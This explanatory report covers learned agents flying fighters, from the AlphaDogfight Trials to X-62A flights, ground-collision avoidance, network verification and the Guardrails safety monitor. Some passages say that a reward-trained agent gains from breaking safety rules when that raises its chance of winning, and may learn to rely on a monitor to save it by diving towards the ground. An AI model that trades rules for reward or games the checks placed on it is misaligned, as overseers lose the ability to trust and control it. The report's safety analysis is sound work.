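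That game favoured software in several ways. The simulator gave each agent its opponent's exact position, speed and orientation. Lockheed Martin's agent also received the angle at which the air met the opponent's wings, which a real fighter would have to estimate from outside. This precision mattered because the scoring cone extended only one degree to either side of the nose, so an error of little more than a degree in the opponent's direction would make every shot miss. Aviation Today (2020) reported that Justin Mock, a weapons-school graduate who co-hosted the broadcast, called the aim of Heron's agent "superhuman" but warned that nobody has perfect information in real combat.

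APL tried to make the match fair. Banger's headset displayed much the same information that the agent received, including a marker that pointed towards the opponent when it was out of view. The agent's F-16 had to stay within the real aircraft's limits, so it couldn't win by turning harder. But Banger still had to read the display and move his hands, while the agent could change its commands every 20 milliseconds.

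Lockheed Martin's engineers moved their agent to a computer with another type of graphics processor, the chip that runs the neural network. The same inputs then produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million, probably because the chips round numbers differently. The agent sent commands 50 times a second, and each difference slightly changed the situation it responded to next. Over a whole fight, the differences could grow enough to reverse the result. To deal with this, the engineers cut the inputs to six decimal places and the commands to two.

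The changes went both ways, so they do not mean that the agent was weaker on one chip than on the other. But they do mean that a tester can learn very little from a single fight. A real aircraft's sensors and control surfaces vary by far more than a millionth, so two flights that begin almost identically may well end differently. To make any claim about such an agent's reliability, testers need many fights under varied conditions, and they must repeat at least some of them on the computer that will fly the aircraft.

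The contest also left out most of the kill chain. The only other aircraft was always an enemy, so no agent had to find a target, identify it or ask for permission to attack. The agents did not have to pull a trigger either, because the simulator subtracted health from an aircraft whenever its opponent had the right firing geometry, with no limit on ammunition. Neither of the Patriot mistakes of 2003 could have happened in the contest, because there were no friendly aircraft to misidentify. The wins are therefore good evidence that software can learn to manoeuvre in a gunfight, which is a small part of mission autonomy, but almost no evidence about whether it would attack the right aircraft.

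Javorsek was cautious about the trials at the time, and spoke of a "limited environment". He estimated that even a perfect, finished system would take about ten years to reach a combat jet such as the F-15 or F-16, although DARPA used learned agents to fly an experimental jet, the X-62A, well before ten years had passed.

### Simulated air combat since 2025

The 2024 survey by Gorton and colleagues recommended more work on combat beyond visual range and on cooperating agents, both of which the AlphaDogfight Trials left out. Later simulations have covered each.

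In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) train a "commander" policy that directs several aircraft of two types. The commander orders each aircraft to fight or escape, and a separate policy flies it. The commander resembles Lockheed Martin's selector but directs a whole formation. To do this, the researchers simplified the simulation by keeping every aircraft at the same height, and the agents still have perfect information.

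Sun and Tan (2026) present a free simulator for long-range missile combat in *BVR Sim*. Its agents have incomplete radar information and a limited number of missiles, and a single fight can include several types of aircraft. An agent trained only on the F-16 won an average of 45.5% of its fights in four other aircraft types without retraining, after the researchers adapted the flight controls to each type. That is a respectable result for unfamiliar aircraft, but a commander would be unlikely to rely on an agent with that win rate.

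In BVR Gym, an earlier simulator, missiles launched automatically, much as damage accrued automatically in the AlphaDogfight Trials. In BVR Sim, the agent instead decides every 0.4 seconds whether to fire, and a fixed rule then picks the target and missile from those available. No simulated human approves the shot, so the agent gets no practice at waiting for approval or being refused.

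## Learned agents flying a real fighter, the X-62A

In December 2022, just over two years after the AlphaDogfight Trials, DARPA put learned agents in control of a real fighter, the X-62A VISTA. This heavily modified two-seat F-16 is flown by the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California. By September 2023, the agents were dogfighting against a crewed F-16. The flights were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), the DARPA programme that the trials had prepared for.

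### An F-16 that imitates other aircraft

VISTA stands for Variable In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft. The jet has flown since 1992, and engineers can program it to handle like a different aircraft. This also made it convenient for testing software pilots.

The F-16's designers made the airframe unstable so that it would manoeuvre better. Its flight computer therefore constantly corrects the jet and treats the pilot's stick movements as requests. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, by Air Force test pilot Search (2025), reports that the ACE agents made the same kind of request through the stick, rudder and throttle. In The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, Que Harris, Lockheed Martin's lead flight controls engineer for the jet, calls the part of the flight controls that accepts the agents' commands a "sandbox for autonomy".

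Safety pilots sit in the cockpit and can disconnect the agent with a switch that does not depend on the agent's software. That independence made the flights acceptable. Kohler (2024) writes in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that machine learning had long been off limits in flight-critical systems because of the high risk and the lack of independent control. Colonel James Valpiani, then the school's commandant, said in 2024 that neither civil nor military aviation had a way to certify learned agents for such systems. The flights relied on safety pilots instead of certification, an option that aircraft without cockpits don't have.

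### From simulated opponents to a crewed F-16

Four teams brought agents to the first flights: EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins laboratory that had built the AlphaDogfight simulator. In 2021, Shield AI had bought Heron Systems, the winner of the AlphaDogfight trials. The jet flew against simulated opponents, using simulated weapons. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulations. DARPA had planned to fly the agents on smaller aircraft first but skipped that stage, which Hefron said saved a year or more.

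The Pentagon counted 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. It is unclear whether the 21 flights include the dogfights against a crewed jet. Kohler gives 21 as the total for the campaign, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* puts all 21 before the dogfights began. Neither gives a separate number for the dogfights.

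In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. The agents defended first, then attacked, and finally flew at the other jet nose to nose. The aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour, presumably their combined closing speed. At that speed they would have collided in about 1.1 seconds if neither had turned.

That was still a much more restrained fight than the simulated one. Under the AlphaDogfight scoring rule, about 84% of the damage a jet could do in a steady head-on pass came at ranges under 2,000 feet. If the real jets never came closer than that, they mostly couldn't use the tactic that won Heron the contest.

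The safety pilots never had to take over in the dogfights, according to Kohler, or in the flights leading up to them, according to Hefron. This is encouraging but weak evidence of reliability. An agent that needed a takeover on 13% of flights would still have about a 5% chance of flying 21 in a row without one. The engineers also kept rewriting the software, so no single version flew all 21 flights.

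The results of the fights are not public, and Hefron declined to say who won, citing classification. A win–loss record would be hard to interpret even if it were released, since the agents kept changing and some fights deliberately began with one aircraft at a disadvantage. Shield AI's president, Brandon Tseng, told The War Zone that the company's fighter agent wins 99.9% of its engagements, but he has a commercial interest in the claim, and in the quoted remark he does not specify the opponents or say whether the fights were simulated.

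Frank Kendall, the Air Force secretary and the programme's best-known passenger, rode in the X-62A in May 2024 as it chased a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). He said afterwards that he would trust the software with the ability to launch weapons. The ride was poor evidence for that, because human operators locked on to the target in the 2024 tests while the agent flew. Kendall saw the agent fly well but did not see it decide whom to attack.

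### Training rules in software

Before the agents could fly near other people, they had to learn rules that the simulated contest had ignored. Hefron said the early simulations had no rules on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure. The engineers added these before the live flights. Collisions were also a danger, and Valpiani cited dozens of them among F-16s and F/A-18s over the last few decades.

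An engineer can put a rule such as "stay 500 feet apart" into the agent's reward by subtracting points whenever the agent breaks it in simulation. The agent then learns to keep its distance, but only because it loses points for getting close. If a win earns 100 points and a violation loses 50, the agent still gains, on average, from any violation that raises its chance of winning by more than 50 percentage points. Raising the penalty makes violations rarer, but too high a penalty may teach the agent to avoid fighting altogether.

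A separate check outside the agent can also enforce the same rule by monitoring what the aircraft is doing. The X-62A had a set of these checks, called "safety trips". The War Zone reports that they defined the permitted range of flight, helped the jet avoid the ground and other aircraft, and restricted the use of weapons. Such a check has to predict danger in advance. At a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour, a check triggered only when the jets were 500 feet apart would leave less than 0.3 seconds to prevent a collision. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a more general system of this kind, Guardrails, which engineers have since flown on the X-62A.

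A member of the ACE team said in DARPA's video that the agents never broke the training rules, which he said "codify the airman safety and ethical norms". This is a better result than the absence of takeovers, because a jet can break a rule without prompting its safety pilot to take over. But only some of the rules translate easily into software. A minimum distance is already a number. Human pilots must also stop a practice fight when they lose track of what is going on, and it is much harder to specify when a neural network has done that. An agent that fights one agreed opponent with simulated weapons also has few chances to violate ethical norms.

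### The gap between simulation and flight

An agent that flies well in a simulator may fly badly in a real jet, because training teaches it to exploit everything in the simulator, including mistakes. Search's simulator uses 13 equations for the F-16's position, motion, forces and engine response. Models of this kind usually make simplifying assumptions, such as a rigid airframe and constant mass, but real wings bend and a real jet gets lighter as it burns fuel. If a simulator slightly overstates how tightly the jet can turn at low speed, an agent trained in it will probably learn to slow down and turn tightly, and a real opponent will take advantage of that.

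Delay causes another kind of error. If the real jet responds to commands a tenth of a second later than the simulated one did, then at a roll rate of 200 degrees per second it rolls 20 degrees too far before the command to stop takes effect. The agent corrects, overshoots the other way and corrects again. Human pilots can get into the same oscillation, but a pilot who notices it can relax his grip on the stick. An agent will ease off in a similar way only if its training included such delays.

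The ACE flights gave the agents data that was easier to use than what a fighter's real sensors would provide. Search explains that an agent received the data it needed about its opponent from the opponent itself, in a description that might contain fewer than 100 numbers. Real sensors could produce megabits of data every second, which other software would have to turn into something the agent could use. Their data can also be wrong or incomplete. Warning receivers report radars that are not there, radar measurements of distance and speed can be ambiguous, and infrared cameras lose aircraft that do not stand out against the sky. Without satellite navigation, a jet's estimate of its own position may also be off by 0.8 nautical miles or more after an hour.

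Hardware changes can reopen the gap after engineers have closed it. Lockheed Martin found in the AlphaDogfight Trials that a different graphics processor could reverse the result of a fight. A new flight computer may alter the timing of commands, and a pod under the fuselage adds weight and drag. An agent that passed its tests before such a change therefore needs to repeat at least some of them.

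ACE teams tested the agent in stages, first in a purely software simulation, then in a simulation connected to real hardware, and finally in the air. Search estimates that the programme cost tens of millions of dollars, and says that its training timelines could run to years. An Air Force team working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got a new type of neural network into live flight within six months. After each flight, engineers could compare the jet's behaviour with the simulator's, correct whichever was wrong and try again. Most of the changed lines of code were presumably for these corrections. This method makes a simulator trustworthy only for manoeuvres that someone has flown. Predictions would be most useful for dangerous manoeuvres, but those are the hardest to check safely in flight.

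### Measuring whether pilots trust the agent

DARPA's plan to let an agent do the dogfighting depended on pilots' trust. General Mark Kelly, a former head of the Air Force's Air Combat Command, warned that fighter pilots would resist uncrewed wingmen unless they were completely satisfied that the aircraft were safe to fly with.

To study this, the University of Iowa flew Air Force test pilots in L-29s, two-seat training jets with sensors in the cockpit that recorded the pilots' physical responses. The pilots managed a larger battle while the software handled the close fight, and the researchers looked for signs that the pilots trusted or distrusted it. In January 2023 the Test Pilot School also used simulators to examine how well pilots and agents agreed. DARPA planned "trust-calibration" flights in the X-62A for later that year.

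Bodily signals are at best indirect evidence of trust. A pilot's heart beats faster under high g whoever is flying, and a pilot may be tense because the battle-management task is difficult. Calibration is a bigger problem, because an air force needs pilots to rely on an agent when it is reliable and take over when it is not. Patriot crews in 2003 trusted their system too much. A measure of trust is therefore useful only alongside a measure of the agent's performance. A pilot who relaxes because the agent is good may well produce the same readings as one who relaxes because he has never seen it fail.

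### Missile evasion and infrared intercepts in 2026

The next tests announced after the dogfights were of missile evasion. In February 2026 Lockheed Martin reported that one of its agents had flown evasive manoeuvres on the X-62A in a project called Have Remy. It was the first time a Lockheed agent had directly controlled the aircraft. According to Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026), students at the Test Pilot School defined the scenario, and the company trained the agent in hours on billions of simulated missions. The students then flew it through more than 100 test points, each a planned manoeuvre under set conditions.

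When the system detected the launch of a simulated surface-to-air missile, the agent took over and manoeuvred without the pilot touching the stick, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force’s X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin’s Tactical AI*. Engineers recreated the agent's behaviour in their simulator and sent corrected versions of the agent back to the jet within hours. They also tested software that monitors how closely an agent's flying matches its simulated performance. This software could be one of the project's more useful products, since it might warn a crew that the agent is in unfamiliar conditions.

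Lockheed Martin calls the transfer from simulation to flight "robust" but gives no figures for it. At most, the tests showed that the aircraft flew the manoeuvres as the simulator had predicted. They could not show whether those manoeuvres would defeat a real missile, because the missile was simulated. Evading a real missile also involves chaff, flares and electronic jamming (The Aviationist, 2026).

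In April 2026, HAVE HEAT dealt with the sensor problem. Engineers fitted the X-62A with Lockheed's Legion Pod, which detects the heat of other aircraft and, unlike radar, transmits nothing. The agent used the pod's live data to steer into position against a crewed T-38 training jet. It made 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026).

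Air Force spokesman Chase Kohler told Air & Space Forces Magazine, for its article *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, that a person had locked on to the target in the 2024 dogfights, but this time the software did so itself. The software had therefore taken over at least the tracking step of the kill chain against a real aircraft, in addition to the manoeuvring. This is a significant step because the agent could no longer depend on its opponent to supply perfect data on its position.

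The figure of 27 is less informative than it looks because Lockheed Martin does not say how many intercepts the agent attempted, how far away the T-38 was when the pod detected it, or whether its crew tried to escape. The X-62A is a one-off test jet carrying an operational pod, although a Lockheed executive said the tests had closed the loop from sensor to action "aboard an operational combat aircraft".

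The announced tests leave out most of what would make an enemy hard to fight. Nobody has reported jamming the agent's sensors, feeding it false targets or having it distinguish an enemy from friendly and civilian aircraft. Search, writing before HAVE HEAT, also listed contested environments and non-cooperative adversaries among the things VISTA lacked. The crewed F-16 fought back in 2023, but it also sent the agent its position.

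HAVE HOLIDAYS, a parallel test series in April, included software meant to help sensors recognise targets, according to InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026). But recognising a type of aircraft is only part of deciding that it is hostile. The tests used simulated weapons or none, so no agent has had to decide whether to fire a real missile.

### VENOM and combat beyond visual range

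Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, said that dogfighting was only "the problem to solve" so that testers could start flying learned agents, and that every lesson would apply to "every task you could give to an autonomous system". The lessons about loading, limiting and disconnecting an agent probably apply widely, but the tactical lessons are less useful. Gorton and colleagues note that combat beyond visual range first became common in the Vietnam War and has gradually become the main form of air combat.

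DARPA's successor programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), focuses on combat with several aircraft on each side. Its agents will have to cope with incomplete information and with concept drift, a change in the world that makes their earlier training less reliable. For example, an enemy might adopt new tactics or a new missile.

Longer range gives a person more time to approve a shot but makes the target harder to identify. ACE's dogfights did not include target identification.

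AIR will use ordinary F-16s that the Air Force is converting under a programme called VENOM (Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model). The Air Force planned six conversions, and the first jets arrived at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in April 2024. The kit connects an agent to the flight controls and sensors without altering the jet's core software, according to DARPA (2026), and a pilot can switch between human and AI control. This should make it much easier to test the same agent on several aircraft, which was impossible with the single X-62A.

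According to Stassis (2026), in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*, check flights began in June 2026, and about a month later an agent flew one of the jets with a pilot monitoring it from the cockpit. DARPA calls this testing with a "human on the loop". Here the phrase refers only to the pilot's ability to take back the controls, not to who would approve or veto a shot.

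Flights with several VENOM aircraft at once are still to come. Valpiani, who had since moved to DARPA to manage the programme, said in July 2026 that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform in the confusion of war and how far people could trust it there. In September, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* still described combat beyond visual range as the next step.

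The X-62A is getting a new radar, more computing power and modern data links. The Air Force expects to finish installing the radar and make limited test flights by the end of 2026, then begin more demanding tests in early 2027. Once the upgrade is complete, the jet is due to work alongside the VENOM fleet. Organisers of a research meeting in August had hoped to choose three experiments for the 2027 and 2028 fiscal years. They received more than 30 proposals, InternetUA reports.

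## Limits on the software pilot, from ground-collision avoidance to Guardrails

Learned agents have so far flown the X-62A and the VENOM jets with a pilot aboard who could take over. An aircraft without a cockpit needs another way to keep its software from flying it into the ground or out of its permitted airspace. Engineers generally use run-time assurance, in which a simpler, checkable system monitors the controller in flight and overrides it before it breaks a limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes this system as a filter between the controller and the machine. One group of engineers can then design the filter purely for safety while another designs the controller for performance. Some American F-16s have had a similar system since 2014, but it overrides a human pilot.

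### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

A fighter pilot can pass out in a hard turn, lose track of which way is up, or concentrate on a target for too long. Any of these can send an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites US Air Force statistics in which such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The company developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory.

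Auto GCAS uses the jet's navigation data, a digital terrain map and a model of the aircraft's performance to predict whether the jet is about to hit the ground. If so, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot doesn't have to do anything, but can override it.

The height at which the recovery must begin depends on how the jet is flying. A jet diving at 45 degrees and 200 metres per second loses about 290 metres in a steady 5 g pull-up. If it is upside down and needs a second to roll upright first, it loses about another 140 metres. A fixed minimum height would be too low for some dives and needlessly high for others. Auto GCAS waits until the last moment, which matters because fighter pilots often dive or fly low on purpose and would probably switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

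During development, testers recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure, according to Airman magazine's *Point Of Recovery*. In service, the system has rescued a student with the Arizona Air National Guard who lost consciousness in a high-speed manoeuvre. It began rolling his F-16 upright, and he regained consciousness in time to help pull the aircraft up.

The latest count, from the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli subsidiary, is that the system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. It dates from 2 December 2026, when the company announced that it would equip Israel's F-16s with the system (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives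 an older count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. These counts depend on a judgement about what the pilot would otherwise have done. In three incidents involving the F-22, which has its own version of the system, the Air Force Safety Center counted three saves and Lockheed Martin only one, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet*. Even so, a dozen rescued jets is much stronger evidence than there is for any learned agent.

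Fitting Auto GCAS to older aircraft is difficult. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) explains that Taiwan's early F-16s have analogue flight controls and need new hardware and software to use the system. In December 2025 one of Taiwan's pilots passed out at 20,000 feet and woke at about 6,000 feet after repeated radio calls from his wingman. In January 2026 another Taiwanese F-16, still without the system, crashed into the sea. A former F-16 instructor warned against blaming that crash on the missing system, because Auto GCAS takes data from the mission computer and would not have worked if that computer had failed. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy is about to install the system on its F/A-18E/F and EA-18G jets.

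### Why a neural network is hard to verify

Nobody can prove that a human pilot will never dive into a hill, so it makes sense to monitor the aircraft instead. A neural network, however, is a fixed piece of mathematics, so in principle someone could prove what it will do. Formal verification tries to prove that a statement about the network holds for every possible input in some range, whereas testing only checks examples.

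*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) explains why verifying a neural network can become impractical as the network grows. In a common type of network, each node computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the sum is positive, the node passes it on, and if it is negative, the node passes on zero. Once we know which nodes are passing on zero, the rest is simple linear arithmetic. But each node can be in either state, so a network with n nodes has up to 2ⁿ combinations. With 300 nodes that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that there is one.

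Katz and colleagues tested their method on networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its developers had stored its advice in a table of over two gigabytes, which was more than certified aircraft computers could easily handle. They then tried replacing the table with 45 small networks that needed less than three megabytes in total. Each network has 300 nodes. It takes in the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five options: carry on, or turn weakly or strongly to the left or right.

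Engineers had tested an earlier version of the system on 1.5 million simulated encounters. These tests could not rule out a mistake by the networks, because distance and speed vary continuously and a network can give a bad answer between two tested points. The new method, Reluplex, searches for an input that would break a given rule. It lets the values at some nodes temporarily break the network's arithmetic, then repairs them one at a time. It considers a node's two states separately only if repairs keep failing, and it often had to do this for only about a tenth of the nodes.

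The researchers proved, for example, that in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead, none of the 42 networks they checked would ever advise carrying on. They proved another rule, about the score for carrying on when the other aircraft was distant and much slower, for 41 networks in about 110 hours of computing, but ran out of time on the other four. They also found an input for which one network's advice contradicted the original table, a fault that retraining was to correct.

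It seemed reasonable to require that the networks never rate carrying on as the worst option when the other aircraft is far away and slow, but 35 networks broke this rule. The researchers then decided that the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. A proof is useful only if the rule being proved is well chosen. None of these proofs established that an aircraft following the advice would avoid a collision, which also depends on how both aircraft move.

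Verification tools have improved a great deal since 2017, but Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call neural network verification "an open problem" in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The competition's tasks still include the ACAS Xu networks, which have about 13,000 adjustable numbers each. The largest network has 138 million, but for that network the tools only have to check whether small changes to the pixels of a given picture could change its label. This is far easier than checking the network's behaviour on every possible picture.

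Rounding is a problem here too, as it was when Lockheed Martin moved its dogfighting agent to a different graphics processor. The organisers of the 2026 competition tightened their rules because an input very close to a limit may violate that limit on one computer but satisfy it on another. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may therefore not hold on the aircraft's computer.

A dogfighting agent is much harder to verify than ACAS Xu because each of its commands changes the situation it faces next. To prove that the agent will never hit the ground, a verifier would have to combine the network with equations for the jet's motion and allow for anything the opponent might do. Researchers attempt this kind of proof, but only on very small systems. One of the 2026 tasks is to determine whether a learned controller keeps a simulated quadrotor drone stable. The drone moves in only two dimensions,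 and the network has 275 adjustable numbers.

### How Guardrails finds a way out

Run-time assurance avoids most of this difficulty because engineers don't have to predict every command the agent might give if a separate system can stop the dangerous ones. Auto GCAS stops them by switching control from the pilot to itself. Guardrails, the system described in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, takes control gradually and can hold a jet at the edge of its limits without completely taking over.

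Engineers begin by writing each limit as a safety function, h, which is positive when the jet is inside the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For a floor at 18,700 feet, h is the jet's height minus 18,700. For a geofence, a line on the map that the jet must not cross, the team converted the distance to the line into a time to collision. When there are several limits, h is the smallest of their values, so it turns negative as soon as the jet breaks any limit.

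A jet can have a positive h and still be unsafe. For example, a jet in a steep dive 300 feet above its floor is still within the limit, but will soon break it no matter what the pilot or computer does. Guardrails therefore needs a backup manoeuvre, which in these tests was a level 180-degree turn. The computer repeatedly simulates what would happen if the jet began this turn immediately. It records the lowest value of h along the simulated path and checks whether the jet would complete the turn. The smaller of the two results is h_I. If h_I is zero or more, the backup still works, and Guardrails keeps the jet within the set of states where this is true.

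The size of this set depends mostly on how tightly the jet can turn. At speed V and bank angle φ, the radius of a level turn is

R = V² / (g tan φ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. At 200 metres per second and 60 degrees of bank, R is 40,000 / (9.81 × 1.732), or about 2.35 kilometres. The wings have to produce 1 / cos 60°, or twice the jet's weight, so the pilot feels 2 g. A jet heading straight at a geofence must therefore begin this turn at least 2.35 kilometres away, plus the distance it covers while rolling into the bank. At 300 metres per second it would need 5.3 kilometres. A 75-degree bank at the original speed cuts the radius to about 1.1 kilometres, but the load rises to nearly 3.9 g.

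### Blending two commands

Guardrails mixes the command from the pilot or agent, k_d, with the command from the backup manoeuvre, k_b:

k = (1 − λ) k_d + λ k_b

λ = exp(−β · max(0, h_I))

Here k is the command sent to the aircraft, and λ is the backup's share of control. Far inside the safe set, λ is almost zero, so the pilot flies normally. At the edge, λ equals one and the backup has full control. The constant β sets how close to the edge the jet can get before λ becomes large.

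Suppose that β is 0.005 per foot, a value chosen only for illustration, and that h_I is a height margin in feet. The pilot pushes the nose down towards the floor, asking for 0.2 g, while the backup turn calls for 2 g:

| Margin h_I | Backup's share λ | Load command sent to the jet |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 feet | 0.01 | 0.21 g |
| 500 feet | 0.08 | 0.35 g |
| 200 feet | 0.37 | 0.86 g |
| 100 feet | 0.61 | 1.29 g |
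| 0 feet | 1.00 | 2.00 g |

A mixture of a dangerous command and a safe one may still be dangerous. With 200 feet left, 0.86 g is not enough to hold a level jet's height, so the jet continues to sink. As it sinks, the margin shrinks and λ grows, and if the jet reaches the edge of the set, only the backup is flying. The set is defined so that the backup still works from there. This is the core of the mathematical proof that the jet stays inside its limits. The proof holds for any command k_d, so engineers could replace the human pilot with a neural network without changing it.

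Raising β to 0.01 per foot would reduce the backup's share at 200 feet from 37% to 14%. The pilot would keep more control near the limit, but the backup would have to take over more abruptly.

Guardrails enforced the load limits by cutting off any command above the maximum or below the minimum. This was enough because the load on the jet follows the command closely.

### The flights of September 2024

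The team tested Guardrails on the X-62A between 9 and 20 September 2024, with a human pilot at the controls. The jet completed 14 test points over five flights, and the team reports a 100% success rate. The team believes this was the first use of control barrier functions, the mathematics underlying Guardrails, on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. Andrew Singletary, the first author, runs a company that develops such safety software, so he has a commercial interest in the result, but the team published flight recordings that include the system's shortcomings.

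In the altitude test, the jet had a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and then dive through the floor, but did not get past either. The backup's share of control never reached 100 percent, so the pilot always kept some. When he turned away from a limit, he quickly regained nearly all control.

In the geofence test, the pilot flew straight at the boundary. Guardrails banked the jet until it was flying parallel to the line and held it there for about 25 seconds while the pilot tried to roll towards the forbidden side. The hardest tests combined a geofence, an altitude floor and a load limit. In one ten-minute test, the pilot repeatedly tried to break the limits. In another, he turned hard towards the fence with the nose down, then pulled up sharply at the floor. Guardrails let the jet climb but limited the commanded load to 4 g.

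The measured load did exceed its limits by fractions of a g, so the 100% success rate includes some minor violations. In the model behind Guardrails, the load approaches the commanded value smoothly and never overshoots it, but the real aircraft's response is more complicated. Engineers could probably prevent the overshoots by setting the limit a little lower.

When the pilot kept pushing down near the floor, the jet also bobbed gently up and down as the backup's share of control rose and fell. The team could have reduced this by giving the backup more control, but had decided that pilots should keep a good deal of authority near the limits. It might reasonably have chosen differently for an agent, since there would be no pilot aboard to be bothered by the interventions. Guardrails also began to intervene farther above the floor than necessary, which could deny a fighter some useful airspace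 in combat.

### What the model leaves out

The proof applies to a simplified model of an aircraft, not to the X-62A itself. The model treats the jet as a single point that always travels in the direction its nose is pointing. It has no equation for airspeed and leaves out wind. A steady wind of 20 metres per second blowing towards the geofence would carry a jet nearly 400 metres farther during the backup turn worked out above. If the computer had calculated a clearance of 200 metres, the jet would cross the geofence. Engineers can add a safety margin for wind, but someone has to decide how large it should be. In some tests, the aircraft also lost speed rapidly, and the team suggests further limits to prevent this.

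Auto GCAS has a similar weakness, since it depends on satellite navigation and a terrain database. Any such monitor relies on its measurements, so an enemy who can falsify a jet's position can also mislead the system that is supposed to keep the jet inside a geofence.

The tests did not include an AI pilot. This doesn't affect the proof, but it could matter in practice. An agent trained without Guardrails may respond badly if its commands no longer have their usual effect, because its training never included that situation. Training it with Guardrails switched on could cause a different problem. An agent that never hits the ground in the simulator loses no reward for diving at it, so it may learn to rely on Guardrails to prevent a crash.

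Simulation provides some evidence that a learned controller and a monitor can work together. Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, trained an agent to hold a simulated F-16 at a set speed by controlling its throttle. They then added faults such as noisy measurements, delays and a throttle that could not open fully. Under the hardest conditions, the agent alone met its speed requirement in 12 of 20 runs. With a monitor that predicted the jet's speed and allowed for errors in the prediction, it succeeded in 19 of 20. But the monitor made the agent slower to settle at a new speed even in easy conditions, where settling took 6.3 seconds instead of 2.3. The simulated jet flew straight and level throughout, so the experiment did not test dogfight maneuvers.

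Preventing collisions between aircraft is harder than preventing collisions with the ground, because a monitor that simulates an escape has to assume where the other jet will go, and an opponent may do something else. The Guardrails team lists collision avoidance as future work. Lockheed Martin and the US government have developed a separate automatic system for avoiding mid-air collisions and combined it with Auto GCAS, but the company describes it as a way to prevent crashes in training exercises.

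### Why the method cannot settle whether a target is lawful

Guardrails suits limits on height, position and load because the jet can measure all of these, engineers have good equations for how they change, and a manoeuvre can return the jet to safety. Some limits on weapons meet the same conditions. For example, a monitor could block any launch outside a set area or while the jet is over a city.

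For weapons, a safe backup is easy to find, because the aircraft can always hold its fire until launch. The monitor has to switch between firing and holding fire rather than blend the two, since a missile can't be partly launched. Defining h is harder. An engineer might define it as the estimated probability that a contact is a military aircraft, minus 0.95, and block the shot whenever the result is negative. The monitor would then guarantee that the jet never fires when the estimate is below 0.95. But the estimate comes from the jet's own sensors and software, possibly from another neural network, and could be wrong. Even if the estimates were perfectly calibrated, one in 20 of the contacts rated at exactly 95% would not be military aircraft.

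A monitor can also work correctly but enforce the wrong criteria. Checking that the Patriot software had applied its criteria correctly would not have saved the British Tornado in 2003, because the criteria were too broad.

Proportionality is even harder to put into an equation, because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. A programmer could make up a ratio between them, and a monitor would enforce it every time, but the programmer would have made the legal judgement in advance, without knowing the circumstances of the attack. A commander can still use a monitor to enforce a judgement that a person has already made, for example by putting a hospital's coordinates on a no-strike list.

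### HAVE HOLIDAYS and certification

The Air Force returned to automatic limits in April 2026 with HAVE HOLIDAYS, a test series that ran alongside the infrared intercepts on the X-62A. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that the series included "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. Engineers also installed an agent from an outside supplier. Ground testing for both series took less than three months.

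Combining these two tests makes sense because an air force that buys agents from several companies and replaces them often cannot examine each one for years. A monitor that works with any agent would let the air force try new ones with less risk. However, Kohler gives no results for the safety rules and does not identify the method behind them, so HAVE HOLIDAYS shows that the Air Force is pursuing the idea but adds little evidence that it works.

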